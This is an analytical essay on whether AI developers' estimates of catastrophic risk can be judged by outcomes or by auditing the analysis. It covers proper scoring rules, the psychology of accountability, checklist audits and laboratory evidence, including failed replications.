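# Process Accountability and Outcome Accountability for Judging Risk Estimates

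## Two ways to judge an estimate, and why some estimates cannot be scored

Process accountability and outcome accountability are two ways of holding people responsible for their judgments. Under process accountability, an evaluator considers only how someone reached a judgment. Under outcome accountability, the evaluator considers only the result, such as whether a forecast came true. Psychologists have compared the two for decades, mostly in single-session laboratory experiments. Supporters of each have also argued over which one suits fields such as teaching, auditing, sales, medicine and intelligence analysis.

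The choice matters to anyone who estimates risks, including, more recently, the companies that build advanced AI models ("developers"). A risk estimate is a stated probability that a specified harm will occur within a specified time, and governments may come to act on developers' estimates. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act when the forecast probability of a disaster passes a set threshold, with a pause in development as the most natural response. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on federal oversight of AI, defines adequate safeguards partly by the probability and magnitude of catastrophic risks. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess how the largest developers manage those risks.

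But if the catastrophe has never happened, nobody has a result to check the probability against. This makes it attractive to judge the risk analysis instead, meaning the scenarios, model, data, expert judgments and calculations the developer used to estimate that probability.

### Who answers to whom, and for what

Accountability is the expectation that someone else will evaluate you, usually with a duty to explain yourself and with consequences. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) treats it as a question of who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Changing any of these may change how people behave. For example, an analyst who answers to a boss with known opinions is in a different position from one who answers to a stranger.

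Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency helps with this, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise what is published. A developer that posts a risk report on its website has been transparent, but nobody has yet held it to account. The consequences need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens gives the example of audit offices that can expose mismanagement but must leave it to parliament to act.

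An investment manager at a bank shows how much turns on the "for what". Under process accountability, the bank's reviewers ask whether she researched the companies she bought, stayed within the risk limits and wrote down her reasons. A careful decision that lost money gets full marks. Under outcome accountability, the bank looks at her returns at the end of the year and doesn't ask how she got them. Under hybrid accountability it evaluates both, with a stated weight on each: half of her bonus might depend on the review and half on the returns. (Process accountability itself can be anything from an open request for reasons to a fixed checklist.)

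Banks use hybrids of process and outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe the RAROC (risk-adjusted return on capital) guidelines, which Charles Sanford introduced at Bankers Trust in the mid-1970s. Traders who stay within the risk limits can earn a lot by being right, but those who break the limits can be fired for making too much money.

The main argument for judging process is that luck affects outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports the standard argument that holding people responsible for results beyond their control is unfair and inefficient because it rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Tetlock and Mellers express the same idea in a simple economic model. An employee's output is y = a + e, where a is effort and e is noise, and the wage is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. Pure process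 accountability sets b to zero, which the employee will want more as the environment gets noisier. The employer's best choice is less clear. It would like to pay for skill rather than luck, but more noise also makes it more tempting to push blame for mistakes down the chain of command.

Defenders of outcome accountability expect process accountability to produce what Patil and colleagues call "cosmetic compliance", in which people follow the approved procedures but results don't improve. Patil and colleagues also cite a field study that found a fairly strong link between support for outcome accountability and suspicion of the people being evaluated. Managers often assume, without saying so, that results are harder to fake than effort.

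That assumption is shaky. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. A team of forecasters could similarly improve its results by taking on more easy questions. Still, the suspicion is reasonable when the evaluated party has a stake in the answer, as a developer does. The usual remedy is to check results, but that may not be possible with a catastrophe.

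### Scoring a forecast that resolves

When results do arrive, outcome accountability has a good tool for judging probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grade that gave forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to hedge, or "play the system". Forecasters who knew how the bureau would grade them could do this because it was often easier to work out which forecast would earn the best grade than to predict the weather.

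The Brier score compares the probability a forecaster gave each possible outcome with 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, then adds up the squared differences. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, certainty about something that fails to happen, scores 2. If a forecaster gives rain a 75% chance and it rains, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If it stays dry, the score is 1.125. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. In Brier's worked example, it rained three times out of ten, and the ten forecasts had an average score of 0.19. Someone who could not tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

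To see why honesty pays, suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability p and reports f. The score that the forecaster should expect is

2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²] = 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)².

The forecaster's report does not affect 2p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the weather is. The rest, 2(f − p)², is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 75% expects a score of 0.375 if they report 75% and 0.5 if they report 100%.

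A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of rewarding forecasters with the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely expects a reward of 0.625 for reporting 75% and 0.75 for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed proper rules into a general method of assessing probability forecasts during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

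With many resolved forecasts, anyone can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If rain forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Checking this for weather takes a few months.

### Scoring a forecast that does not

Suppose a developer believes the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 32,000, which it can reach by choosing favourable inputs for its analysis. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, we learn very little about whether the reported figure was accurate, because that outcome is very likely under either probability.

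Ten years without an event provide almost no evidence about whether its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 32,000. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten such years is 0.999 to the tenth power, or 0.9900. If it is 1 in 32,000, the chance is 0.9997, which is about 1% higher. So even when 1 in 1,000 is the true figure, an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up 50.2% confident in the false one after ten years without the event. It would take about 3,100 such years to produce odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

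The Brier score does no better.

| | Developer reports 1 in 1,000 (its belief) | Developer reports 1 in 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a quiet year | 0.000002 | 0.000000002 |
| Score in a year with a catastrophe | 1.9960 | 1.9999 |
| Expected yearly score, given the developer's belief | 0.0019980 | 0.0019999 |

Lower scores are better, so the false report scores better in every year without a catastrophe, and the developer's own estimate implies a 99% chance of a decade without one. The honest report still has the better expected score, as it must under a proper scoring rule, because the false report does worse in the rare year with a catastrophe. But the expected advantage is 2(0.001 − 0.00003125)², or about two millionths of a point a year on a scale from 0 to 2. A weather forecaster who believes 30% and reports 10% worsens their expected score by 0.08 of a point per forecast, about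 forty thousand times as much, and learns the outcome the next day. An advantage of two millionths of a point is very unlikely to outweigh any commercial reason for publishing a low number.

Honesty also benefits the developer only if it can still be scored after a catastrophe. The benefit comes entirely from the year of the catastrophe, after which there may be nobody left to penalise or to impose the penalty. If that year is left out of the calculation, honesty loses the developer about two millionths of a point a year, and its best report is zero, whatever it believes.

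*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a different formula, the logarithmic score, for threats to humanity's survival. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. It separates very low probabilities from extremely low ones much more sharply than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. In the example, the false report would score about 3.5 points lower than the honest one if a catastrophe occurred, and the expected advantage of honesty rises to about 0.0025 of a point a year. The incentive to be honest is therefore larger, but its timing is unchanged, because the false report still scores better in every year without a catastrophe. This would be true under any strictly proper rule,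 since such a rule must favour the lower of two forecasts when the event does not occur.

Karger and colleagues would keep forecasts of existential risk unbiased and let policymakers weigh underestimates against overestimates afterwards, because deliberately skewed forecasts damage forecasters' credibility. Others would abandon proper scoring rules here, on the grounds that underestimating an existential risk is far worse than overestimating it. Keeping the forecasts unbiased seems right, but it leaves the score as weak as before. A rule that penalized low estimates more heavily would have the same problem, because the penalty could be applied only after the catastrophe.

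Waiting longer does not always make an estimate possible to score. Tetlock and Mellers list objections to scoring political forecasts that apply at least as strongly to forecasts of catastrophes. A warning can prompt the action that makes it look wrong. A forecast that assumes one policy is hard to score if the government adopts another. If a developer reports a high risk, adds safeguards and then goes a decade without a catastrophe, the record is equally consistent with an accurate warning and a false alarm. The event itself can also be hard to define. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that many potential harms from advanced AI have neither occurred nor even been meaningfully imagined, so analysts cannot write a complete list of the events that need probabilities.

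So far, argument has not made up for the lack of outcomes to score. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had subject specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) explain their estimates to each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's estimates much. If they had disagreed about next month's weather, they could have checked whose estimates were better a month later.

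An estimate is unresolved if no observation will confirm or refute it in time to reward or penalise its author. Many estimates about AI do resolve within months, such as a developer's prediction of how a coming model will do on a test. Abaluck, whose tripwire depends on forecasts of disaster, accepts that disasters are too rare to test the forecasters' calibration and would test them on more frequent events.

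### The argument for auditing the analysis

If nobody can score the number, the work behind it is still there to inspect. A process audit is an independent examination of a risk analysis, covering its methods, inputs and documentation. It may end in a process score, a numerical grade for the quality of the analysis that makes no reference to how things turned out. The proposal is that such an audit can replace scoring the forecast. Spelled out, it has five premises:

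1. Outsiders can observe the quality of the process.
2. Reviewers can grade it consistently, so that the same analysis gets about the same grade from different people (reliability).
3. The grade predicts the accuracy of the estimate (validity).
4. Developers that expect a grade produce better analysis.
5. Developers that expect a grade report the number they believe.

None of these follows from the others. Reviewers could agree perfectly because they all like thorough footnotes, even though these might have nothing to do with accuracy. A grade could predict accuracy well among people who have never heard of it, then stop doing so once they learn what earns points. A developer could commission an excellent analysis, learn a great deal from it, and still publish a number from the favorable end of the range it supports.

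Premise 3 is hard to test because checking whether the grades are valid requires outcomes to compare them with. Researchers can make that comparison for questions about elections or missile tests, but they then need a reason, beyond the grades themselves, to think the result carries over to questions that never resolve.

How much of the list the proposal needs depends on what "replace" means, because a proper score serves several purposes when events resolve. One is to motivate care, since people who expect to be scored have a reason to do the work properly. An audit could serve this purpose even if its grades were only a rough guide to accuracy, as long as reviewers can see the work and the prospect of review improves it. Another purpose is to rank developers, so that a government or an insurer knows whose estimates deserve more trust. For ranking, the grades must be consistent and predict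 accuracy, but it hardly matters whether they make anyone try harder.

Eliciting a true belief, which is the purpose of proper scoring rules, depends on premise 5, and good analysis does not guarantee that premise. The most demanding job is certifying a number, which means telling a regulator that 1 in 1,000 is close enough to the truth to act on. Even a proper score can do this only indirectly, through a long record of good calibration. If a process score is valid, highly graded analyses tend to produce more accurate estimates than poorly graded ones, but every estimate in the highly graded group could still be too low by a factor of 32. An error that large could determine whether a tripwire like Abaluck's is triggered. With the threshold at 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer in the example has to pause if it reports what it believes, but can continue if it doesn't.

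## From open questions to fixed checklists: the forms of process accountability

The strength of the case for auditing depends partly on the kind of audit. An auditor could ask a developer to explain in its own words how it reached a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000, then press it with questions. Or the auditor could give the developer a form with two hundred boxes and check that every box is ticked. Both are process accountability, but people respond to them very differently.

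### A range from loose to tight

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, describe process accountability as a continuum. At the tight end, an organisation specifies every step of the job, as on an assembly line. At the loose end, people must give reasons to an audience while knowing as little as possible about what it wants. Laboratory experiments mostly use the loose form, in which participants know only that researchers will read and judge their reasons.

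For their own forecasting experiment, Chang and colleagues wanted something in between, which they call "autonomous-professional" accountability. Their guidelines prompt forecasters to ask useful questions, such as how often similar events have happened, but let the forecasters work out the answers. The researchers compare this to the best-practice guidelines that trainee doctors receive for diagnosing new patients.

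American intelligence analysts work under something similar. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce the standards that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative analyses where appropriate and argue logically. A reviewer has to decide whether an argument is logical, so an analyst can't satisfy "uses logical argumentation" by ticking a box. One standard, that analysts should make accurate judgments, is about results. Its caveat is that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and that reviewers can check it only afterwards, if the necessary information turns up. That information won't be available in time to judge an unresolved estimate.

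In a loose audit, the auditor would only ask the developer to explain its estimate and hold an interview. A stricter audit might require the developer to consider several routes to a catastrophe, justify each input and record where its experts disagreed. The tightest audit would fix the list of scenarios, the source of every input and the formula for combining the inputs. The developer would then do only the arithmetic, and the estimate would reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the standard.

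### What people do when they expect to explain themselves

The usual account of how people react to accountability is the social contingency model of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) calls it by far the most influential foundation for research on accountability. Tetlock emphasises that people want the approval of those they answer to, and want to get it without more mental work than necessary. How they pursue it depends on whether they know the audience's views and on when they learn that they will have to answer for themselves. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* divides the timing into three stages, in which someone thinks about a problem, commits to a judgment, and then goes on thinking when it is too late to change it.

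People who know from the start that they will have to explain themselves, but don't know what the audience thinks, can't win approval by simply agreeing with it. Their best option is to find a position that will withstand objections from any side, so they look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else does. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. In an early experiment that Sluga describes, Tetlock asked people to take positions on controversial social issues. Their private notes showed more complex thinking, with more sides of the issue considered and connected, when they did not know the audience's views. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their judgment gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew this before they began evaluating the evidence.

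Suppose a developer learns that an auditor will question its next risk analysis, but doesn't know whether the auditor thinks the risk is high or low. The auditor might criticize a low estimate for missing scenarios or a high one for inflating them, so the analysts' best preparation is to look for any missing scenarios themselves. This is the most promising mechanism behind premise 4, that developers who expect a grade produce better analysis.

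People who know their audience's views tend to move towards them. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. It wins approval, and it also saves work because an audience is less likely to demand rigour from someone who agrees with it. Sluga gives the example of a manager who rates employees and then has to face them. The employees all want high ratings, so ratings drift upwards.

If a developer knows that its auditor accepts any risk estimate below 1 in 10,000 a year, its analysts know when they can stop looking for problems. A developer whose auditor has a reputation for alarm might instead raise its estimate, with no better reason. In both cases the developer and the auditor end up agreeing, and a regulator learns almost nothing from their agreement.

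The analysts also answer to their employer, whose preferences they can usually tell when a new model is ready for release. Adding an auditor with unknown views doesn't remove this second audience. Sluga suggests that where an audience's bias is unavoidable, as with the inflated ratings, the organisation can add another audience that wants the opposite. But groups within a company may also disagree about what makes a good justification. In advertising agencies, according to *Do the Right Thing*, people in research or account service are likely to favour the quantitative style of their supervisors, while people in creative departments favour empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify a decision can push each group further towards its own style. An AI company's safety researchers and product managers could likewise give the same auditor quite different kinds of analysis, each convincing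 to their own colleagues.

In the third case, people are held accountable only after they have committed themselves to a judgment. They can no longer change it, so they look for arguments in its favour, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. If a developer publishes an estimate of 1 in 32,000 in March and the government appoints an auditor in June, the analysts may work hard all summer, but they will probably produce a longer document with better references and the same estimate. A business simulation by Fox and Staw, which Sluga cites, suggests that people persist most strongly with a failing course of action when their audience is sceptical and their jobs are insecure. A hostile auditor could easily create both conditions.

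Telling the developer about the audit in advance solves this only in the first year, because by the second the developer has a published estimate to defend. The intelligence standards include consistency over time, with an explanation for any change. I expect a rule like that to discourage large revisions here, since the developer could repeat last year's figure without explanation but would have to justify a tenfold increase at length.

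In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He says accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to justify what they said before. A government might find auditors whom developers respect. Keeping the auditors' views unknown is harder, because anyone can read their past reports and see which analyses they approved.

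### Why the laboratory version is unusually gentle

Most of the evidence in favour of process accountability comes from experiments that used loose forms of it. In their 2014 review, Patil and colleagues argue that this makes the evidence hard to apply to real organisations, which teach newcomers the approved way of doing things and expect them to follow it. In the vast majority of the experiments, participants who had to explain their process did not know what the researchers considered a good one. Participants who answered for outcomes often knew what standard the researchers would compare their answers with, such as the predictions of a statistical model or the judgments of (fictitious) experts.

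In many experiments that compared process with outcome accountability, the process standard was also vaguer than the outcome standard. If vagueness makes people think harder, process accountability could produce better results even if the focus on process had no effect.

Patil and colleagues also suspect that researchers showed the two groups different amounts of respect. They usually promised the process group an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which can feel like real interest in what someone thinks. Some outcome groups got no conversation, just a bonus for good results. Small changes in wording matter too. An inspector is much more likely to give an order ("you will be required to explain") than to make a polite request ("we ask that you explain"). Patil and colleagues cite other experiments in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative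 and less trustworthy.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it. Sluga proposes a way to test it: collect the instructions from past experiments, ask a fresh group of people how they come across, and see whether those ratings predict the size of the effects. Sluga is also less troubled by the gap between the laboratory and the office. If an arrangement that exists only in the laboratory works better than the ones organisations use, organisations could copy it. (Sluga adds that this defence covers only the features that they really could copy.)

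A regulator could copy some features of the laboratory version. Auditors can be polite, and they can publish their standards for reaching an estimate without revealing what they think the right number is. But they would find it hard to keep the standards secret, because a company that could lose permission to sell its product will reasonably insist on knowing the rules beforehand. A compulsory audit will therefore almost certainly be tighter than the laboratory version, and probably less friendly, so it may not have the same benefits.

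### When people know the approved procedure

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied two errors in using a prescribed rule, following it too closely (excessive conformity) and straying too far from it (excessive deviation). They used a multiple-cue probability-learning task, in which participants see several pieces of information, predict an outcome from them, and learn through repetition how much weight to give each piece. The information predicts the outcome imperfectly, so even the best rule sometimes fails.

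A made-up example shows how much accuracy each error loses. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and the best possible rule picks the right one 75% of the time. Someone who overrides the rule in a random quarter of cases is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Now suppose conditions change, so that the old rule is right only 55% of the time and a new one would be right 75% of the time. Someone who keeps following the old rule is right 20 percentage points less often than they could be.

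In the experiment, process accountability encouraged errors of conformity and outcome accountability encouraged errors of deviation. In two further studies of group norms, self-focused norms reduced the excessive conformity that came with process accountability, and other-focused norms reduced the excessive deviation that came with outcome accountability. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the advantage of process accountability depends on these norms, how good the prescribed rule is, and how much of the outcome is unpredictable.

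An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen fits this pattern. People who were held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use the rules the experimenters had given them. In their 2014 review, Patil and colleagues interpret this as a sign that outcome accountability can motivate people to look for something better than the established procedure. This search is useful if a better procedure exists, but it only adds mistakes if the rule is already as good as any.

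Conformity is more dangerous in a developer's risk analysis than in this learning task. Participants in the task find out whether their predictions were right, so a bad rule eventually becomes apparent. Nobody gets that feedback on an estimate such as 1 in 32,000. If an audit standard requires developers to base their estimates on past incidents, and a new model can do things that no earlier model could, their estimates may be far too low for years without any visible sign of trouble.

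Conformity is also safer for the analyst, who can say they followed the procedure if things go badly. Tetlock and Mellers describe how this can trap dissenters, whose colleagues may dismiss them as "process deficient" for taking an unpopular position. Outcome accountability at least gives dissenters a chance to be proved right. But an analyst who thinks the company's estimate is thirty times too low has no such chance unless a catastrophe occurs.

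### Procedures for show

Sociologists have a harsher account of fixed procedures. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders see them as signs of rationality and good management. The procedures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Since they can also get in the way, organisations tend to let their actual work differ from the procedures and avoid close inspection that would expose the difference.

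A developer's formal process might consist of a risk committee, a template and three signatures, while the risk estimate itself comes out of a conversation about the launch date. Its staff may still sincerely believe that a company with a risk committee is managing its risks. Tetlock and Mellers report a similar worry about intelligence agencies, that process accountability can become "Potemkin-village facades" that deflect awkward questions from outside. They add that analysts may put effort into convincing their superiors that they are rigorous rather than into understanding the world.

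Michael Power made a related argument about auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls are meant to cover. This is cheaper, and it produces documents that an auditor can check. The audit then reassures everyone, but only on the basis that the controls exist. In the example above, Power's auditor would confirm that the committee met and that all three people signed.

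Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has described the same drift. The essay *accountability sinks* quotes him on junior leaders who defend a bad outcome by saying they followed the process. In his example, someone has at least noticed the bad outcome.

Meyer, Rowan and Power explain how a procedure can survive without doing any good, but they do not measure how often that happens, so their work does not show that audits are usually rituals. Their argument is strongest where results are hard to observe, because an empty procedure and a useful one then look alike from outside.

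### What standards are good for

Fixed standards have advantages, some of which matter more when nobody can check the answer. Chang and colleagues point out that standard practices contain what an organisation has learned about what works, which spares people from repeating their predecessors' mistakes. These practices can also protect against known errors of judgment. An analyst who has to look up how often similar events have happened is less likely to rely on whichever example comes to mind. With no results to learn from, a developer's analysts may have few other ways to discover such mistakes.

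Standards also help outside auditors, who will know much less than the developer about how its models work. A required list of topics gives the developer less choice about what to discuss than a free-form explanation would.

Following a standard can also protect an honest analyst from blame. An analyst who reports a high risk may delay a valuable product, and if no catastrophe follows, her colleagues may remember her for raising a false alarm. She is safer if she can show that she followed the agreed method, though having followed it is a poor excuse for a lazy analysis.

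A fixed checklist can also make estimates easier to compare. If every developer defines a catastrophe in its own way and picks its own scenarios, a regulator can't tell whether one company's lower number reflects a safer model or a narrower definition. With common definitions and a common list of scenarios, the regulator could at least see where two estimates differ, but couldn't conclude that either is right, since both developers could be missing the same scenario.

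*Accountable for What?* reports an online experiment that found little support for two intuitive ideas, that specific rules make people's decisions more alike and that vague rules make people think harder. In the experiment, 151 alumni of a public administration programme at Utrecht University, most of them civil servants, chose which of three projects to reduce plastic waste deserved funding. One group relied on professional experience, a second received general criteria that needed interpretation, and a third received detailed criteria. Everyone had to justify their choice in writing, knowing that researchers would read it.

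As the researchers expected, the group without rules took the longest, wrote the most and reasoned in the most complex way, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People with general criteria, however, wrote less and reasoned less complexly than people with detailed criteria. Surprisingly, people without rules agreed with each other more than people in either group with rules did, and by a statistically significant margin. Detailed criteria may have reduced the influence of personal taste. In that group, 52% recommended the project they personally preferred, compared with 61% without rules and 66% with general criteria, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

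A follow-up with 84 students compared detailed rules with none, and warned students that the experimenter would pick someone to explain their choice in front of the class. It is hard to learn much from this experiment because students given detailed rules were no more likely than the others to say they had specific criteria to follow. Both experiments were also too small to detect small effects. They are weak evidence against the trade-off between thought and consistency, but they count against assuming that a more detailed audit standard will automatically make analyses more comparable.

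Someone can know exactly how an auditor wants an analysis set out without knowing which conclusion the auditor favours. This is a gap in the researchers' theory, which treats a specific rule like an audience with known views because people can learn from either what will be acceptable. Tetlock's early experiments varied what people knew about the audience's opinions. For auditing developers, it would be useful to know what happens when the method is public but the auditor's opinion is unknown.

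### Distrust and the choice of system

*Accountability and Ideology* (Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues, 2013) reports two studies in which working managers' political views predicted which system they preferred. When the researchers left the policy area unspecified, conservatives preferred outcome accountability and liberals preferred process accountability. The split widened for public schools but reversed for affirmative action, where liberals preferred outcome accountability.

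Trust could explain the reversal. As Patil and colleagues explain, American liberals at the time tended to be more suspicious of corporations, and conservatives of public-sector employees and their unions. Each side wanted to hold the people it distrusted strictly accountable for outcomes but was willing to let those it trusted explain themselves.

Evidence of cheating did little to change managers' minds. When they read that teachers had responded to outcome accountability by tampering with test scores, liberal managers mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge process instead. Conservative managers mostly concluded that the schools were as bad as they had thought and needed tougher outcome accountability. When they read that corporate personnel managers had manipulated their numbers on minority advancement, each side made the argument the other had made about the teachers.

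Tetlock and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives did agree once they had clear evidence about how trustworthy the employees were and how tightly effort was linked to success. Neither kind of evidence is easy to get for a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe whether more careful analysis brings the number closer to the truth, and the developer's honesty about such numbers is itself in dispute. People will probably rely on their general opinion of AI companies instead.

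If this pattern holds, people who distrust developers will want to judge them by results. They can't do that for a catastrophe, so the nearest substitute is probably a tight checklist, which leaves developers little room for excuses but also signals distrust and rewards conformity. People who trust developers will be happier with an open conversation, which gives developers a reason to cultivate trust. Hall and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which politically skilled people manage the impression they make, gain trust, and so face less accountability. A developer could do the same without improving its analysis.

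Whichever system a regulator starts with may be hard to replace. Managers in the 2013 studies who discovered that employees had subverted their preferred system favoured adjusting it over switching to another. A regulator that behaved the same way would respond to developers gaming its checklist by adding more items to it.

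## What laboratory experiments found, and what failed to replicate

Since the early 1990s, researchers have compared the two systems by giving people the same task and varying what they are held accountable for. Sluga reviews these comparisons and finds that most favour process accountability. But independent researchers have repeated only a few of them, and those replications found weaker effects or none.

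### Experiments that favour process accountability

In a 1992 experiment, Simonson and Staw tested several ways to reduce escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. People who expected to answer for how they made their decisions put fewer additional resources into a failing project than people who expected to answer for the results. Simonson and Staw thought the cause was self-justification. Someone judged on results has a reason to keep hoping the project will recover, while someone judged on reasoning can admit that it failed and still be evaluated well. A developer whose risk analysis turns out badly after two years of work on a model faces a similar temptation, so this result would be useful if it replicated.

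Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) studied probability judgments, which are closer to risk estimates. In their two experiments, people who answered for their process judged probabilities more accurately than people who answered for outcomes. The comparison with people who answered for nothing was less impressive. Process accountability did not improve their overall accuracy. It improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other. (Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination.)

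Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that process accountability had the drawback of making people take more information into account, whether or not it was relevant. Participants don't seem to have looked up more information, since Sluga notes that the average number of cues they used per judgment did not differ significantly between the groups. Similarly, Tetlock and Boettger found that having to explain oneself sometimes strengthened the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information.

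Suppose a developer's analysts have one strong piece of evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon, and forty pages of irrelevant test results. Those results shouldn't affect their estimate of the risk. But analysts who expect an auditor to ask whether they considered everything may give the results some weight and make a more moderate estimate.

Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) tested how well participants' judgments of job interviewees predicted supervisors' ratings of the interviewees' work. This is a good test because the ratings come from real jobs. The study is among those usually cited in favour of process accountability, and they attributed participants' good performance to thoroughness.

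*How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an investment experiment by Dalla Via and colleagues, including van Rinsum, that found a large gap between participants under outcome accountability and those under process accountability. The 83 participants, all students, played a manager at a clothing retailer that had tried out longer opening hours. They studied a year of performance data and chose how much to invest in the project, from nothing to €100,000. The best answer was €52,000, because the company would start to lose money above that. Participants in the outcome group knew they would be evaluated only on how close they came to the best amount. Those in the process group had to write a justification and answer for its quality.

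Only 5% of the outcome group chose the best amount, compared with 33% of the process group. Eye-tracking showed that the process group searched the data more thoroughly. This is some of the best evidence about why process accountability might work, since most researchers had only guessed. One rival guess was that answering for outcomes is more stressful, but according to Sluga, only one study measured stress, and it found about the same amount in both groups.

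The groups were small, though. Dalla Via and colleagues also gave half of each group a diagram showing how the project's effects led to one another, for example from on-time deliveries to customer satisfaction to income. If the four groups were about equal, each had roughly 21 people, so a 5% success rate is one person. The diagram raised the outcome group's success rate to about 30%, or about six people, but didn't further help the process group. A simple diagram was therefore almost as good as process accountability. Van Rinsum adds that the diagram helped even though it showed straight-line effects and the true ones were curved.

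A regulator could require a diagram like this in every risk analysis, whatever else it audits. But the researchers knew the answer was €52,000, so they could draw a diagram that pointed towards it. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a diagram that omits the real cause might lead analysts to look in the wrong place.

### Cues that add up and cues that interact

De Langhe and colleagues (2011) studied when process accountability helps, using a multiple-cue learning task like the one Patil, Tetlock and Mellers used to study conformity. Participants played marketing managers and predicted the popularity of a phone for elderly people from four cues (its colour, size, shape and keyboard layout). They saw the right answer after each prediction.

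In one version of the task, each cue added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, whatever its other features. To use made-up numbers, a blue phone might gain 4 points over a red one, and a large phone 3 points over a small one. A careful person can work out each effect separately and add them up. Process accountability made people more accurate in this version. People in the process group also described their thinking as more deliberate and analytical, which fits the idea that people work out a method when they have to explain it.

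In the other version, popularity was a curved (quadratic) function of the cues, so the effect of one cue depended on the others. Suppose blue adds 4 points to a large phone but takes 4 points away from a small one. Someone who studies colour by itself will find that blue phones are on average no more popular than red ones and conclude that colour doesn't matter. Psychologists think people often handle such tasks by remembering similar cases instead of working out a rule. The two groups were about equally accurate in this version. De Langhe and colleagues suggested that this kind of recall is largely automatic, so trying harder to reason doesn't improve it.

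An analyst estimating catastrophic risk can study unrelated scenarios separately. If three such scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total risk is very close to 3 in 10,000. But the parts within a scenario usually interact. If a developer relies on two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a shared flaw means they always fail together, both fail 1 time in 100. An analyst who knows both failure rates but wrongly assumes independence would therefore underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of 100.

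Interaction is easier to handle on paper than in one's head, because once an analyst has written down that two probabilities must be multiplied, a calculator can multiply them. The curved version was hard because the rule was hard to find. A developer also has to find the rule, but without seeing the right answer after every attempt. The analysts can't rely on memory either, because there are no past AI catastrophes to remember. The most important part of the problem therefore seems closer to the version in which process accountability didn't help, though it could still help with the more routine work of weighing evidence about each scenario.

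### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

The Simonson and Staw result has the worst replication record. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. (FORRT is an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research.) Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wanted to study how the two kinds of accountability work together, so they had good reason to hope that the original effects would appear. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible and found no effect. They then tried again with more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation than Simonson and Staw had used, but neither kind of accountability made a difference.

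FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two replications of Staw's original 1976 experiment on escalating commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. One had mixed results and the other failed. People surely do escalate sometimes, but the experiments may not produce this behaviour reliably enough to test remedies such as process accountability.

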